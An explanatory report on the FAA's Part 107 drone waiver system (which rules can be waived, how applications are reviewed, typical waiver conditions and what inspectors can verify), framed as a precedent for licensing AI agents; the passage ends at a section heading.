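# Revocable operating permissions for autonomous systems: the record of FAA drone waivers and what it implies for AI agents

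## What permission does a drone operator need in the United States?

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation and writes the rules for flying drones. An operator who wants to do something the rules forbid can ask the FAA for written permission, which names its holder, lists conditions and usually has an end date. The FAA can withdraw this permission. The agency has granted such permissions to drone operators since 2014, creating a fairly long public record of a government licensing partly automated machines case by case. That record makes them a natural comparison for permits for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks without human approval of each step. There is much less experience with permits for these systems.

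Most drone flights need no special permission, and the ordinary commercial operator flies under the general rule. The Government Accountability Office's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), an audit for Congress, cites an FAA forecast that the commercial fleet would pass one million drones by the end of 2025 and reach 1.18 million by 2029. The auditors counted just over 1,000 approved waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the people responsible cannot see the drone with their own eyes. One waiver can cover many drones, so these figures don't show what share of the fleet flies under a waiver.

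### What the general rule allows

Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which the FAA published in June 2016, covers civil drones that weigh less than 55 pounds at takeoff, including attachments. Anyone who holds the right pilot certificate and stays within the rule's limits can fly for business without asking the FAA to approve each job.

The limits in *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation, are written for a small aircraft flown close to its pilot. The pilot must be able to see the drone throughout the flight, without binoculars or a camera feed, well enough to know its position and heading and to notice other aircraft, though an appointed observer may do the watching. The drone may fly no higher than 400 feet above the ground, except close to a tall structure, and no faster than 100 miles per hour.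 It must give way to all other aircraft, keep clear of clouds, and carry no hazardous material. No one may fly more than one drone at a time. Flight at night requires a flashing light visible for three miles and a pilot with up-to-date training.

The rules for flying over people depend on how much harm the drone could do by falling on them. A drone that weighs 0.55 pounds or less and has no exposed blades that could cut skin may fly over people with few further requirements. For heavier drones, Part 107 limits the injury to what a rigid object would cause by transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy, or 25 foot-pounds in a category with tighter limits on where the drone may fly. A drone can also qualify with a full airworthiness certificate, the FAA's approval that an individual aircraft is fit to fly.

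### Which rules the FAA can waive

A waiver is an FAA certificate that lets a named holder depart from particular Part 107 rules under stated conditions. The FAA grants one after finding that the proposed operation can be safe under those conditions. Only ten provisions can be waived, all listed in section 107.205 (eCFR, *List of regulations subject to waiver*, 2016).

| Section | The ordinary rule | What a waiver can permit |
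|---|---|---|
| 107.25 | No flying from a moving aircraft, or from a moving vehicle except over sparsely populated land | Launching from a moving truck in a town |
| 107.29 | A flashing anti-collision light at night and in twilight | Flying without the light |
| 107.31 | The drone stays within sight | BVLOS flight |
| 107.33 | Duties of a visual observer | Using an observer who does not meet every requirement |
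| 107.35 | One drone per person | One pilot running a fleet |
| 107.37(a) | The drone gives way to all other aircraft | A different right-of-way arrangement |
| 107.39 | No flight over people outside the permitted categories | Flight over people with another kind of drone |
| 107.41 | Air traffic control must authorize flight in controlled airspace | Flight there without the usual authorization |
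| 107.51 | Limits on speed, height, visibility and distance from clouds | Faster or higher flight |
| 107.145 | No flight over moving vehicles outside set conditions | Flight over traffic |

The FAA may not waive two of these rules, the line-of-sight rule and the rule on moving vehicles, for anyone who carries other people's property for pay. This restriction has shaped the delivery business, because a company that wants to fly parcels across a city cannot do so under a Part 107 waiver and must get permission another way.

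The FAA cannot waive the requirement for a certified pilot or the ban on careless or reckless flying. It also cannot waive section 107.19, which makes one designated pilot the final authority over the flight and requires that pilot to be able to direct the drone. A certified person therefore remains responsible for the flight under any waiver.

### Five permissions

Operators and journalists often use "FAA approval" for any of five different things.

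The pilot certificate belongs to an individual. An applicant must be at least 16, be able to read, speak, write and understand English, and pass a test on subjects such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures. Someone who already flies conventional aircraft can usually take a training course instead of the test. Holders must refresh their knowledge every 24 months. Trevor Wischnewsky, who oversees delivery drones near Dallas for Flytrex, already had the certificate when he applied for the job. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a profile of him in MIT Technology Review, the company also requires an FAA-approved training course that lasts several weeks.

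The waiver applies to an operation. Sky Elements, a Texas company that stages drone light shows, had one for its December 2024 show over Lake Eola in Orlando. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated that show because a falling drone seriously injured a child. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a single pilot operating 500 drones. Without the waiver, the one-drone rule would have required 500 pilots.

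An airspace authorization is permission to fly in a particular place. Around many airports the air is "controlled", which means that air traffic control manages who enters it, and section 107.41 forbids flying a drone there without prior authorization. Suppose a roof inspector works a mile from an airport with a control tower and keeps the drone in sight and no higher than 100 feet. The inspector has broken no operating limit and needs no waiver, but does need an authorization. The two are easy to confuse, partly because section 107.41 is also on the list of waivable rules. According to the aviation law practice Rupprecht Law, a waiver of that section removes the need to get an authorization. The FAA now takes requests for operational waivers through a new online system, while airspace requests stay in the old one, according to its *Part 107 Waivers*.

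An exemption frees an operator from regulations that are not on the waiver list, including rules written for conventional aircraft. Before Part 107 existed, the FAA granted exemptions under section 333 of a 2012 statute. It now grants them under the successor provision, section 44807 of the federal transportation code. Part 107 does not apply to flights that an operator chooses to make under such an exemption, or to drones weighing 55 pounds or more.

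Delivery companies typically need relief from two requirements. Every pilot must watch for other aircraft and avoid them, which a pilot who is miles away cannot do by eye. The aircraft must also have a type certificate, the FAA's approval of its design. FAA's *Operations of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Deliveries* describes section 44807 exemptions as a stand-in for type certificates until the agency issues those more routinely. For example, the delivery company DEXA's DE-2020 drone is on the Secretary of Transportation's list of aircraft approved under section 44807, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *DEXA Achieves FAA Part 135 Certification and S-1 List Approval* reports.

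DEXA also holds the remaining permission, an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rules for small commercial carriers. The certificate belongs to the company and lets it carry goods for pay. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* describes a five-phase process and four grades of certificate, from one for a carrier with a single named pilot to a "standard" certificate with no fixed limit on the operator's size. Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, obtained the first Part 135 certificate for drones in 2019. It was a single-pilot certificate that allowed one flight at a time, according to the law firm Wiley's article *UAS Drone Delivery Gets Off the Ground*. UPS Flight Forward received the first standard certificate for drones in October 2019. The FAA's strategy report *Drone Normalization* (2026) puts the number of drone carriers at seven.

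Before a certified carrier can start flying, the FAA must also issue it operations specifications, a document that authorizes particular kinds of flight in a particular area. In its environmental review of drone delivery, the FAA calls this the approval that ultimately enables the flights. Zipline, an established delivery company, was going through this kind of local review in November 2026. Walsh (2026) reported in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* that the company wanted to make up to 130,000 deliveries a day around Phoenix and Tucson.

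So a delivery company needs certified pilots, a carrier certificate with its specifications, an exemption and, near airports, an airspace authorization. More than half of the 15 industry groups interviewed for GAO's *Drones* (2023) said that the FAA had not made clear what it looked for in requests for advanced operations, and some had received conflicting answers from different offices. The FAA also withdraws these permissions separately, so revoking a pilot's certificate does not end the employer's waiver, and ending a waiver does not revoke anyone's certificate.

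### From exemptions to general rules

The permissions accumulated over about a decade, and the order in which they arrived explains some of the untidiness.

- 2014: The FAA grants the first section 333 exemptions to drone operators.
- 2015: It requires owners to register small drones.
- 2016: Part 107 replaces individual exemptions for most small commercial drones and introduces the waiver.
- 2019: Wing and UPS Flight Forward become the first drone air carriers.
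- January 2021: The FAA publishes two further rules. One allows routine flight at night and, for qualifying drones, over people. The other, known as Remote ID, requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location.
- 2023: The agency issues exemptions for BVLOS flight, a year after an advisory committee proposed a general rule for it.
- August 2025: The FAA proposes that general rule, Part 108, which would replace many case-by-case approvals.

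Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal to finish the Part 108 rule, which set a deadline of December 7, 2026. The final text had been under White House review since July and was still there on December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The FAA calls its method "crawl-walk-run", meaning that it allows a few operations, collects data, and then writes a rule for everyone. Night flight went through the whole cycle. Until 2021, each operator who wanted to fly after dark needed a waiver. Once a new rule allowed night flight generally, the FAA cancelled all the night waivers on May 17, 2021, according to its *Part 107 Waivers Issued*. The number of ended waivers is therefore a poor measure of misconduct, since many ended because the new rule made them unnecessary.

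### How autonomous the permitted drones are

Federal rules define an unmanned aircraft as one that flies without the possibility of "direct human intervention from within or on the aircraft". The definition covers drones whether a person or a computer steers them, and those that fly under FAA permissions vary widely in how much of the steering is automated.

At one end, a photographer steers a camera drone by hand and keeps it in view. Software may hold the drone steady, but the photographer decides every movement.

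In a light show, by contrast, each drone follows a flight path from a file that the company loads before takeoff. The pilot watches the swarm by eye and through telemetry, the position and status data the drones send back. According to the NTSB report on the Orlando accident, the file with the final flight paths had not reached the drones, and several of them collided soon after launch. The pilot considered pausing the show but concluded that it was safer for the audience to let the remaining drones finish. He was formally in command of every aircraft, but by then in practice he could only decide whether to pause them all.

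Delivery drones need less direct control from a pilot. Wischnewsky monitors as many as ten Flytrex drones at once from an operations center and is trained to take over if something goes wrong. He once brought a drone back when the wind rose seconds after takeoff. Around Dallas, competing companies' drones also share their coordinates over a common network, which helps them keep apart without anyone having to see them.

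Avoiding other aircraft is the hardest task to automate, and most companies have not automated it. Most approved BVLOS waivers rely on receivers that pick up the position signals many crewed aircraft broadcast. The GAO auditors found that, with the available detection tools, the operator must generally steer the drone out of the way. Some drones carry software that makes the maneuver itself. One company the auditors met has FAA approval for a system that detects aircraft by their broadcasts or their sound, and its drones then avoid them without waiting for a person.

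The proposed BVLOS rule would go further in this direction. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), operators complained in public comments that staff called flight coordinators would give high-level commands through an automated system and could no longer fly the drone directly. The FAA, quoted in DroneXL (2025), reasons that the pilot's role has already been shrinking as aircraft take on more of the work.

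All of this automation is fairly narrow. Even the drone that avoids a helicopter on its own has been sent by someone to a known address, within an area and height limit that the FAA can specify. It does not choose its task or look for new ways to complete it, while an AI agent may do both. The record is therefore most useful for showing how a regulator grants a company permission to run automated machines, attaches conditions to that permission and revokes it. It is much less useful for understanding machines whose own choices create the risk, because every waiver to date has required a certified pilot to be able to direct the aircraft.

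## What must an applicant show to get a waiver?

Under eCFR's *§ 107.200 Waiver policy and requirements*, an applicant must supply a complete description of the proposed operation and a justification establishing that it is safe under the terms of a waiver certificate. The FAA may issue the waiver if it finds that the operation "can safely be conducted" under those terms. It can also add any limits it considers necessary, and the holder must comply with them.

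The rule does not define "safely" or set an acceptable accident rate, so reviewers rely on FAA guidance and their own judgment. The burden of proof is on the applicant, so the FAA can refuse a waiver without showing that the flight would be dangerous. It warns that it will turn down any application that fails to identify hazards and propose safeguards.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a company wants to inspect ten miles of power line by drone, across farmland far from any airport. The pilot will work from a parked van and soon lose sight of the drone, so the company needs a waiver of section 107.31, the line-of-sight rule.

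The company applies through the Aviation Safety Hub, the FAA's new online portal, following the steps in the FAA's *Request and Manage a Part 107 Operational Waiver*. It names a Responsible Person, who answers to the FAA for flights under the waiver. It lists its drones, gives dates and a location, and answers questions about the flight. The system uses those answers to suggest which rules the company needs waived. The company can also upload a concept of operations, which describes the aircraft, crew, place and procedures. Software reads the first 150 pages and drafts answers to the FAA's safety questions, which the company should check before submitting.

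The FAA asks how much the drone weighs, how the company will keep it inside the planned area, and whether the pilot can end the flight immediately. It also asks what experience the pilot must have and how the Responsible Person will know that the crew is competent. Its main concern is how the operation will stay safe in unusual circumstances.

The company then works through the hazards one at a time, using the method in the FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information*. For each hazard, it estimates how severe and how likely the effects are, first without safeguards and then with them, and it must give the reasoning and data behind the claimed improvement. To guard against losing the radio link between pilot and drone, for example, the company might program the drone to fly back to its launch point, but the FAA notes that an automatic return can itself carry a drone over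 people. Reviewers also look at the radio equipment. The FAA advises against controlling a distant drone over unlicensed frequencies, because their users have to accept interference from everyone else.

The hardest part of the case is showing that the drone will avoid other aircraft. If the company uses people to watch the sky, it must calculate how far the drone can fly from an observer. FAA reviewers assume that a person generally notices an approaching aircraft at about 1.5 miles. The observer then has to judge its direction and tell the pilot. The pilot has to choose and enter a maneuver, and the drone has to get clear. In the FAA's worked example, this takes 30 seconds. Low-flying aircraft average about 120 knots, so the other aircraft covers one nautical mile in that time. That leaves half a mile as the farthest the drone may fly from an observer.

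In the example, however, the 1.5 miles are statute miles in one line and nautical miles, which are about 15 percent longer, in another. With consistent units, the limit shrinks to about 0.3 nautical miles, and the power line would need roughly fifteen observers instead of nine. Needing even nine helps explain why companies would rather rely on sensors.

A company that does so faces a different burden of proof. The FAA judges the whole system by whether the drone ends up at a safe distance, and it counts aircraft that broadcast their position separately from those that don't. A receiver might pick up every broadcasting aircraft and none of the others, and a blended average would hide that. How much evidence the FAA wants depends on the risk:

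- For low-risk tests at a particular site, the applicant's own statement and data may be enough.
- For medium-risk flights, the applicant should bring validation by an independent party and meet a published industry standard.
- For high-risk flights, the FAA may require that it or a foreign regulator it recognizes certify the drone and its detection system.

When the FAA wrote this guidance, soon after the January 2021 rules on flight at night and over people, it had not accepted any detection technology as sufficient. It treated the approvals it had already given as test cases.

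FAA reviewers read only the excerpts of an operations manual that bear on the safety questions, and the agency stresses that this is not approval of the manual. It also does not evaluate a drone's software unless the drone goes through type certification. When one pilot flies many drones, the FAA relies instead on distance and on keeping people out of the area, so that no one is hurt if the software fails. A drone flying at 400 feet should stay at least 400 feet horizontally from anyone not involved in the operation, and farther if it is fast or glides well.

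After the company applies, an FAA reviewer can ask for more information. If the company does not answer within 30 days, the FAA cancels the application. The agency tries to decide within 90 days and issues either a certificate or a denial letter.

### Why most applications failed

Most applicants never made an argument about detection distances. The FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis*, last updated in 2022, noted that many applications were two sentences or fewer.

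Aviation Today (2018) reported a webinar in which Kevin Morris, an FAA safety inspector, said the agency had approved 16 percent of the 11,345 waiver applications it had reviewed that year. Nearly 8,000 applications, about five in six of those refused, were refused for incomplete information. Another 800, fewer than one in ten, were refused for an insufficient safety case. Morris gave the example of applicants who promise to stay below the treetops, which does not specify a height because trees vary. Others asked for more than they needed, expecting to bargain down, but this failed because reviewers do not negotiate.

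More than half of the applicants wanted to fly at night, and the FAA refused them at an even higher rate than the rest. Since 2021, most night flights have not needed a waiver. Thousands of the 2018 refusals were for a kind of flight that the FAA later decided was safe enough to allow generally, so the refusal rate is only weak evidence that the agency was stopping dangerous operators from flying.

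An independent audit by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General (DOT OIG), *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018), reached a similar figure by a different method. It found that the FAA had refused 73 percent of operational requests, such as those to fly over people or BVLOS. It put part of the blame on the agency, which had trouble getting enough information from applicants, handling the volume of requests and, above all, explaining its refusals. It also found a significant backlog of requests to fly in controlled airspace. The delays were partly a safety concern, since operators who tire of waiting may fly without permission.

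The FAA used software to address the airspace backlog. It has published maps showing how high a drone may fly in each area near many airports. According to an FAA filing on omb.report, software now handles requests within those limits almost instantly, while staff review the others by hand. This works because the software only has to look up limits the FAA has already set. The FAA had no preset answers for whether a company could safely fly a drone beyond its pilot's sight. The *A24 Final Report* (2021) from ASSURE, a university research group the FAA sponsors, described safety cases that varied greatly in structure, content and data quality, and called this a major challenge for the agency.

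Applicants still have trouble finding out how the FAA decides on waivers. Since GAO criticized the agency in 2023, it has added a video and a list of guiding questions to its website, but as of August 2025 it had not explained how its offices divide up a review. GAO also found in March 2026 that the FAA was not analyzing its waiver reviews for lessons, even though its "crawl-walk-run" method depends on them.

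### The template approvals of 2015

The FAA had also faced a queue under the section 333 exemptions that preceded Part 107, when its reviews took as long as 215 days. In spring 2015 it began to use contractors and a template. It offered quick approval, called a "summary grant", to requests that closely resembled one it had already granted. A request for daytime flight below 400 feet, within sight and away from people and airports, could qualify. Contractors used a checklist to see whether the paperwork was sufficient, and FAA staff did the final review. The agency granted 34 exemptions in March 2015 and 314 in May. By the summer of 2016 the total had passed 5,500.

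The DOT Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) found that the FAA had relied entirely on what applicants wrote. The FAA did not verify, before or after approval, that operators could meet their exemption's conditions, even one as simple as holding a pilot certificate, and it did not test whether they understood those conditions. The auditors found holders who flew without the required license, and others who said they had not realized that their exemption ruled out night flight. Lawyers often filed the requests, so the only address the FAA had for some operators was a law office.

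The template probably cut waiting time without much reducing scrutiny of the operators, because there had been little scrutiny to begin with. Before 2015 the FAA spent longer reading similar documents, but the auditors do not report that this slower process included such checks.

### What the growth in BVLOS approvals counts

The Inspector General's June 2025 audit reported a much larger increase in FAA approvals for BVLOS operations, from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025) reports that the same audit recorded only 190 BVLOS waivers, held by 134 operators, as of October 2024. The increase therefore cannot be a rise in waivers, although Commercial UAV News presented it as a dramatic one.

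The larger number covers operations that the FAA approved by any route, including exemptions and air carrier certificates. Forecasts put it above one million by 2027, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The figure most likely counts individual flights or operations, many of which can take place under a single permission, since the FAA had certified only six drone carriers and issued a few hundred BVLOS waivers. It is therefore a poor guide to how many applicants the FAA had examined.

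The 190 figure is uncertain. The trade association AUVSI counted 203 BVLOS waivers approved in 2024 alone, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*, so the auditors may have left out some older or expired ones. Either way, the total was in the hundreds.

Despite the growth, operators still relied on people to watch the sky. They made more than 44,000 BVLOS flights under BEYOND, a program in which the FAA works with selected partners to test advanced flights. Only about 2 percent of those flights had no visual observer, McNabb reports, and two participants accounted for 95 percent of the total.

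### AI review and standard police waivers

The FAA has since tried to speed up the waiver process itself. An executive order in June 2025 gave it 120 days to start using AI tools to review Part 107 applications. In its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), the agency wrote that it was starting to process waivers this way, "more quickly and with less labor".

Evans's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI Reviewing It* describes two uses of AI in reviewing waiver applications: a purpose-built tool that compares an application with set criteria, and a general AI model that an inspector asks about a particular application and the rules that apply to it. An internal FAA notice of March 2025 forbids staff to cite AI output as the authority for a decision and requires a person to check it. Evans, who writes on certification for the trade outlet Autonomy Global, expects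 faster and more consistent answers but lists several dangers. A model trained on past decisions may favor applications that resemble past approvals. Two inspectors may put different questions to the same tool, and a refused applicant may not learn how much of the reasoning came from a machine. These are predictions, and Evans does not cite a waiver that went wrong in any of these ways.

A complete, careful application used to be some evidence of a careful operator, and the FAA still regards a good manual as a sign of commitment to safety. Now the agency's own portal drafts the applicant's answers, and many companies use AI to write the supporting documents. This should reduce refusals for missing information, the most common kind in 2018, but it also makes a complete application weaker evidence that the operator is careful.

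For police and fire services, the FAA has largely replaced the individual safety case with a standard form. Police1 reports that in November 2024 the agency introduced a waiver for "shielded" flight, which keeps the drone close to buildings, trees or other obstacles where crewed aircraft rarely go. The applicant initials each condition on the FAA's *Part 107 PSO SO Checklist* and attaches a letter showing that it is a public safety organization, along with a description of why and when it needs to fly this way. It does not have to answer the usual safety questions. Government agencies that fly under Part 91, the general operating rules for aircraft, can get a parallel waiver. In its *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), the FAA explains that it has identified the hazards and acceptable safeguards in advance. About 87 percent of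 applicants choose the shielded version, and the waiver lasts 48 months.

The standard changed as well as the speed. The FAA's earlier guidance to reviewers treated shielding (flying close to obstacles) as a way to meet fewer aircraft, but applicants still had to show how the drone would detect and avoid them. The police checklist makes shielding the main safeguard and requires no radar, acoustic or camera-based detection. The pilot must still give way to other aircraft and monitor a receiver for their position broadcasts throughout the flight. Aircraft that fly unusually low without broadcasting remain a hazard, which the FAA appears to have accepted as small.

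Dronestagram's *FAA Updates Drone Waivers to Boost Safety and Operations* (2023) reported that an earlier template for police drones had cut approval time from more than six months to a few days. According to the FAA's *Drone Debrief*, the agency streamlined its applications again in April 2025 and issued more than 950 waivers in the next eight months, benefiting police, fire and rescue agencies. But an FAA analyst quoted in Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* said his team regularly sees departments shift risk from officers to bystanders while arguing that the waiver is necessary for safety.

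### Delay against proof

Companies outside public safety still mostly go through individual review. AUVSI's estimate of their approval rate, the best available, rose from 9 percent in 2023 to 19 percent in 2024. The 2024 rate is close to the 16 percent Morris reported in 2018, and it predates the AI tools. Approvals grew much faster than the rate, and Inside Unmanned Systems puts the 2024 total at 809 Part 107 waivers, 256 percent more than the year before.

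| Request | Reported time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Airspace authorization within published height limits | Almost instant |
| Standard police BVLOS waiver, 2023 template | A few days, down from over six months |
| Other Part 107 waivers | FAA aims for 90 days; complex cases can take longer |
| Part 135 air carrier certificate | Six to eight months, down from an average of 2.5 years |

AUVSI complains that the FAA uses waivers, a temporary device, as a permanent system and spends scarce staff time on hundreds of similar applications. The FAA's record supports the point about similar applications, since every successful effort to speed up approvals so far has come from deciding a common case once. *American Aviation Act, Sec. 908*, a legislative provision reproduced in AGORA, lets the FAA streamline an application that is substantially similar to one it has already approved.

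An applicant who proposes a new kind of operation has no earlier approval to use as a template. For example, AIN's *FAA Grants First High-seas BVLOS Waiver to Skyways* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FAA granted the drone company Skyways the first BVLOS waiver for the high seas, for a flight that will inspect a pipeline on the way to a Shell offshore platform. A separate waiver route, named after section 927 of a 2024 statute, opened in 2026. Under this route, the FAA asks for more evidence than a Part 107 applicant usually sends, including maintenance and training documents, a flight history and a full risk analysis.

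The auditors object that a document cannot show whether an operator will do what it describes. They are right, but this applies to slow reviews as much as fast ones. The FAA learns hardly more from spending ninety days on an operator's promise to keep observers in place than from spending nine. The paperwork does make an operator think through its possible failures and commit, with a named person responsible, to limits the FAA can later enforce. For a police drone that stays close to rooftops, it probably matters little whether the operator does this on a standard form or in a hundred-page manual.

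Delay is easier to justify when the FAA uses the time to obtain evidence from someone other than the applicant. For higher-risk operations, its guidance already calls for independent validation or certification of the detection system. If a drone will cross a city out of its pilot's sight, a few months of such testing can reveal a fault that a review of the application would miss.

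## What conditions does a waiver impose?

An approved waiver is a certificate of several pages, most of them filled with conditions. A typical example is the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Drone Express, the Dayton delivery company better known as DEXA. The waiver, number 107W-2025-02951, runs from August 25, 2025, to June 30, 2027. It lets pilots fly beyond visual line of sight, over people and over moving vehicles, and does not require observers to keep the drone in view. The company must meet 33 numbered conditions, which the FAA calls special provisions.

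The FAA found the operation safe only on the assumption that the company keeps these conditions. It also warns waiver holders that breaking the terms may violate the waived rule. Drone Express, for example, may fly only in daylight, so a pilot who flew out of sight after sunset could be breaking the ordinary line-of-sight rule, as if the company had no waiver.

### The people who answer for the flights

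The first eight provisions mostly concern people and records. *DEXA Receives National FAA Waiver for BVLOS Drone Deliveries* (McNabb, 2025) identifies the Responsible Person, Russell Kline, as the company's chief regulatory officer. Kline must make sure that pilots and observers know the waiver's terms and the Part 107 rules, and keep written evidence that they do. He must also keep current lists of the pilots, with certificate numbers, and of the drones, with registration numbers. FAA officials can ask to see any of these records, and local police can ask to see the certificate.

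The certificate does not require Kline to be a pilot or to attend flights. Each pilot still commands their own flight, so the waiver gives the FAA a second person to hold responsible.

Later provisions cover what the crew must know. Pilots need documented training in eight subjects, including programming the drone and avoiding other aircraft. Everyone involved must attend a briefing on the route, the launch area and emergency procedures. Crews may train only under the ordinary rules, which require them to keep the drone in sight, so a pilot cannot practice flying a real drone out of sight before doing it on a job.

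The company must also alert others who use the same airspace. Before starting, it must send a copy of the waiver to the local FAA office, to military representatives, and to police aviation units, crop sprayers and helicopter operators that routinely fly nearby. It must also notify any airport or heliport within three miles.

### Limits on the drone and its route

The drone may weigh no more than 25 pounds with its load and fly no higher than 400 feet. The detection system described in the application must be running, and someone must be watching it. Where the system's coverage is poor, the drone may not fly above 200 feet unless the company posts enough observers to watch the air for two miles around the drone.

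The permission to fly over people has several limits. The company must plan routes that avoid people and traffic, may not cross open-air crowds, and may not hover over bystanders even to deliver a package. The drone needs guarded propellers and a working parachute, and over people it must stay at or above 187 feet. The FAA does not explain that figure, but it is probably the height the parachute needs to open. Another operator, whose drone also carries a parachute, has a minimum of 50 feet. Where detection coverage is poor, the 200-foot ceiling also applies, which leaves a drone over people a 13-foot band to fly in.

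The FAA set no wind or visibility limit specifically for Drone Express, but the ordinary Part 107 limits still apply, including three miles of visibility. Any wind limit would come from the drone's manufacturer, whose instructions the company must follow. DEXA designs and builds its own drone, the DE-2020, so if that is the model in the application, the company is following its own limits. The restriction to daylight may reflect the application more than the drone, since the FAA tells applicants it may limit them to daylight if they do not explain how they would operate in the dark.

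The crew must stop flying as soon as it safely can if people or property are in danger, if it breaks any provision, or if the pilot and an observer lose their two-way voice link. If the pilot loses the radio link to the drone, the drone must follow a preset route to regain it. If that fails, the drone must follow the emergency procedure in the application.

When DEXA announced a "national" waiver in July 2025, apparently an earlier version of this one, McNabb reported that it would allow large-scale commercial delivery without case-by-case approvals. The certificate of waiver is more limited. Flights under it may not carry other people's property for pay, and no line-of-sight waiver can allow this. DEXA's paid deliveries therefore still depend on its air carrier certificate.

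The company must also prepare a file for each new site, with a plan of the area, a collision avoidance plan, a check of radio coverage and an assessment of the risk to people on the ground. Before flying there, it emails the final document to the FAA, which may ask for the rest of the file and require changes. The certificate sets no waiting period, so the company can start at a new site without new approval, and the term "national" is fair to that extent.

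### Standard text and fitted text

Two other certificates show how much of this is particular to Drone Express. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) for Flying Lion, a California company, allows one pilot to fly several drones. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Christian Stallings, of Kansas City, relaxes only the rules on line of sight and observers.

| | Drone Express | Flying Lion | Stallings |
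|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 107W-2025-02951 | 107W-2026-01878 | 107W-2024-04170 |
| Ends | June 2027 | July 2029 | January 2029 |
| Special provisions | 33 | 33 | 24 |
| Drones per pilot | One | Up to four | One |
| Light and weather | Daylight only; ordinary visibility limit | Half a mile of visibility; clear of clouds | Ordinary limits |
| Main protection from other aircraft | Detection system or observers | Flying low or close to structures, or observers | Observers |
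| Must stop if GPS fails | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |

The first eight provisions are the same in all three waivers. Five of those eight date back to the first Part 107 waivers, according to the law firm Wiley's *An Overview of the FAA's New Part 107 Waiver Process* (2016). Much of the rest is also nearly identical. All three holders must survey the site, program the route in advance, set an electronic boundary around the area, log maintenance and monitor a receiver for other aircraft's position signals.

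The FAA tailors each waiver mainly by choosing clauses from this stock and filling in numbers. Flying Lion's pilot must keep all four drones within the half-circle in front of him, and they must fly preprogrammed routes. The FAA's 2026 certificate for the Michigan company Ryent allows six drones per pilot and requires each to have an independent system for ending its flight. Falcon Unmanned Systems' 2025 certificate allows twelve and has no such requirement, but they may fly only in daylight and only at restricted sites or around critical infrastructure. These limits are all far below the 500 drones one pilot flew at the Orlando light show. The FAA does not publish the applications, so an outsider cannot tell why one company got four and another twelve.

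Some clauses are tailored to a single operation. When the FAA allowed AIRWOLF Drones (2025) to launch from a moving vehicle, it barred the driver from also serving as observer and required radio contact with the police escort.

Standard clauses can also conflict. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Charlie Krueger waives one rule and imposes 33 provisions. One limits the drone to 14.5 pounds while it is over people, and another limits it to 3.5 pounds at takeoff. Krueger can obey both by staying within the lower limit, but then the higher one has no effect, and it is unclear which the FAA meant. The standard clause on discrepancies does not resolve this, because it only gives the waiver priority over the application.

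The number of conditions in a waiver is a poor guide to how dangerous the FAA thinks the operation is. A two-day waiver for an operator near Saint Louis (2026) had 36 provisions, more than Drone Express's waiver, which lasts almost two years.

### What an inspector could verify

An inspector near a Drone Express flight could see whether it was daylight, whether the drone had its lights on, whether it hovered over bystanders and whether the crew wore identifiable clothing. The drone also broadcasts its identity and location, which helps show who is flying it and whether it has left the approved area. Before takeoff, the inspector could look at the propeller guards and weigh the drone.

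Other conditions produce documents, including the pilot and drone lists, the training records, the site survey and the maintenance log, all of which the company writes itself. A signed and dated log entry is some evidence that a technician did the work, and a false entry would expose the company to a more serious charge than a missed task. The inspector still has no independent record to compare it with.

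For a third group of conditions the FAA has little besides the holder's word:

- whether someone was watching the detection display throughout the flight
- whether the crew checked the parachute for known defects in the previous week
- whether the pilot stopped the flight when a provision was broken
- whether the company has altered the drone's design or software

These include several of the conditions that matter most for safety. Telemetry stored by the drone or the control station might show whether the company met some of them, but the certificate requires only that the control station display the data during flight, not that the company keep it.

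The certificate does not require Drone Express to tell the FAA how many flights it has made, how often its detection system failed or how often the drone lost its link. Part 107's rule on reporting accidents still applies, but the company does not have to report a near miss that hurts no one. The FAA could have required monthly reports in a sentence or two, and the lack of such a requirement looks to me like the most obvious gap in the certificate.

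Some of the terms are also hard for an outsider to find. At least seven provisions set limits by referring to the application, such as limits on the drone's model, crew size and the emergency procedure after a lost link. The company must also follow its own operations manual, but the FAA has read only excerpts of it. The company may revise the manual without asking the FAA, and need only show the changes on request, unless a revision would contradict the application or undercut a condition of the waiver.

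### One current version

The Drone Express certificate replaced an earlier one, number 107W-2025-01747A, which ended when the new one took effect. The FAA routinely amends waivers this way. In 2025 it replaced four earlier waivers with a single certificate for Unmanned Vehicle Technologies. Waivers cannot be transferred, so to move a permission from an individual, Vergil Johnson, to Simple UAV Enterprises, the FAA issued the company a new certificate in 2026 and ended his.

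Drone Express needs an amendment or a new waiver to use a different model of drone or parachute, and it may replace a broken part only with an identical one. Software upgrades count as maintenance, so each one requires a test flight under the ordinary rules before the drone flies under the waiver again.

Provision 2 bars the company from combining the waiver with any other waiver, authorization or exemption unless the FAA specifically agrees. Without this rule, a holder could assemble an operation that the FAA never reviewed. For example, if Drone Express obtained a second waiver that let one pilot fly five drones, it could fly all five out of sight, although the FAA had assessed only one drone out of sight and five in sight. The company also cannot use the automated system for airspace requests, so near an airport it must ask the FAA's air traffic staff directly.

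### The right to cancel

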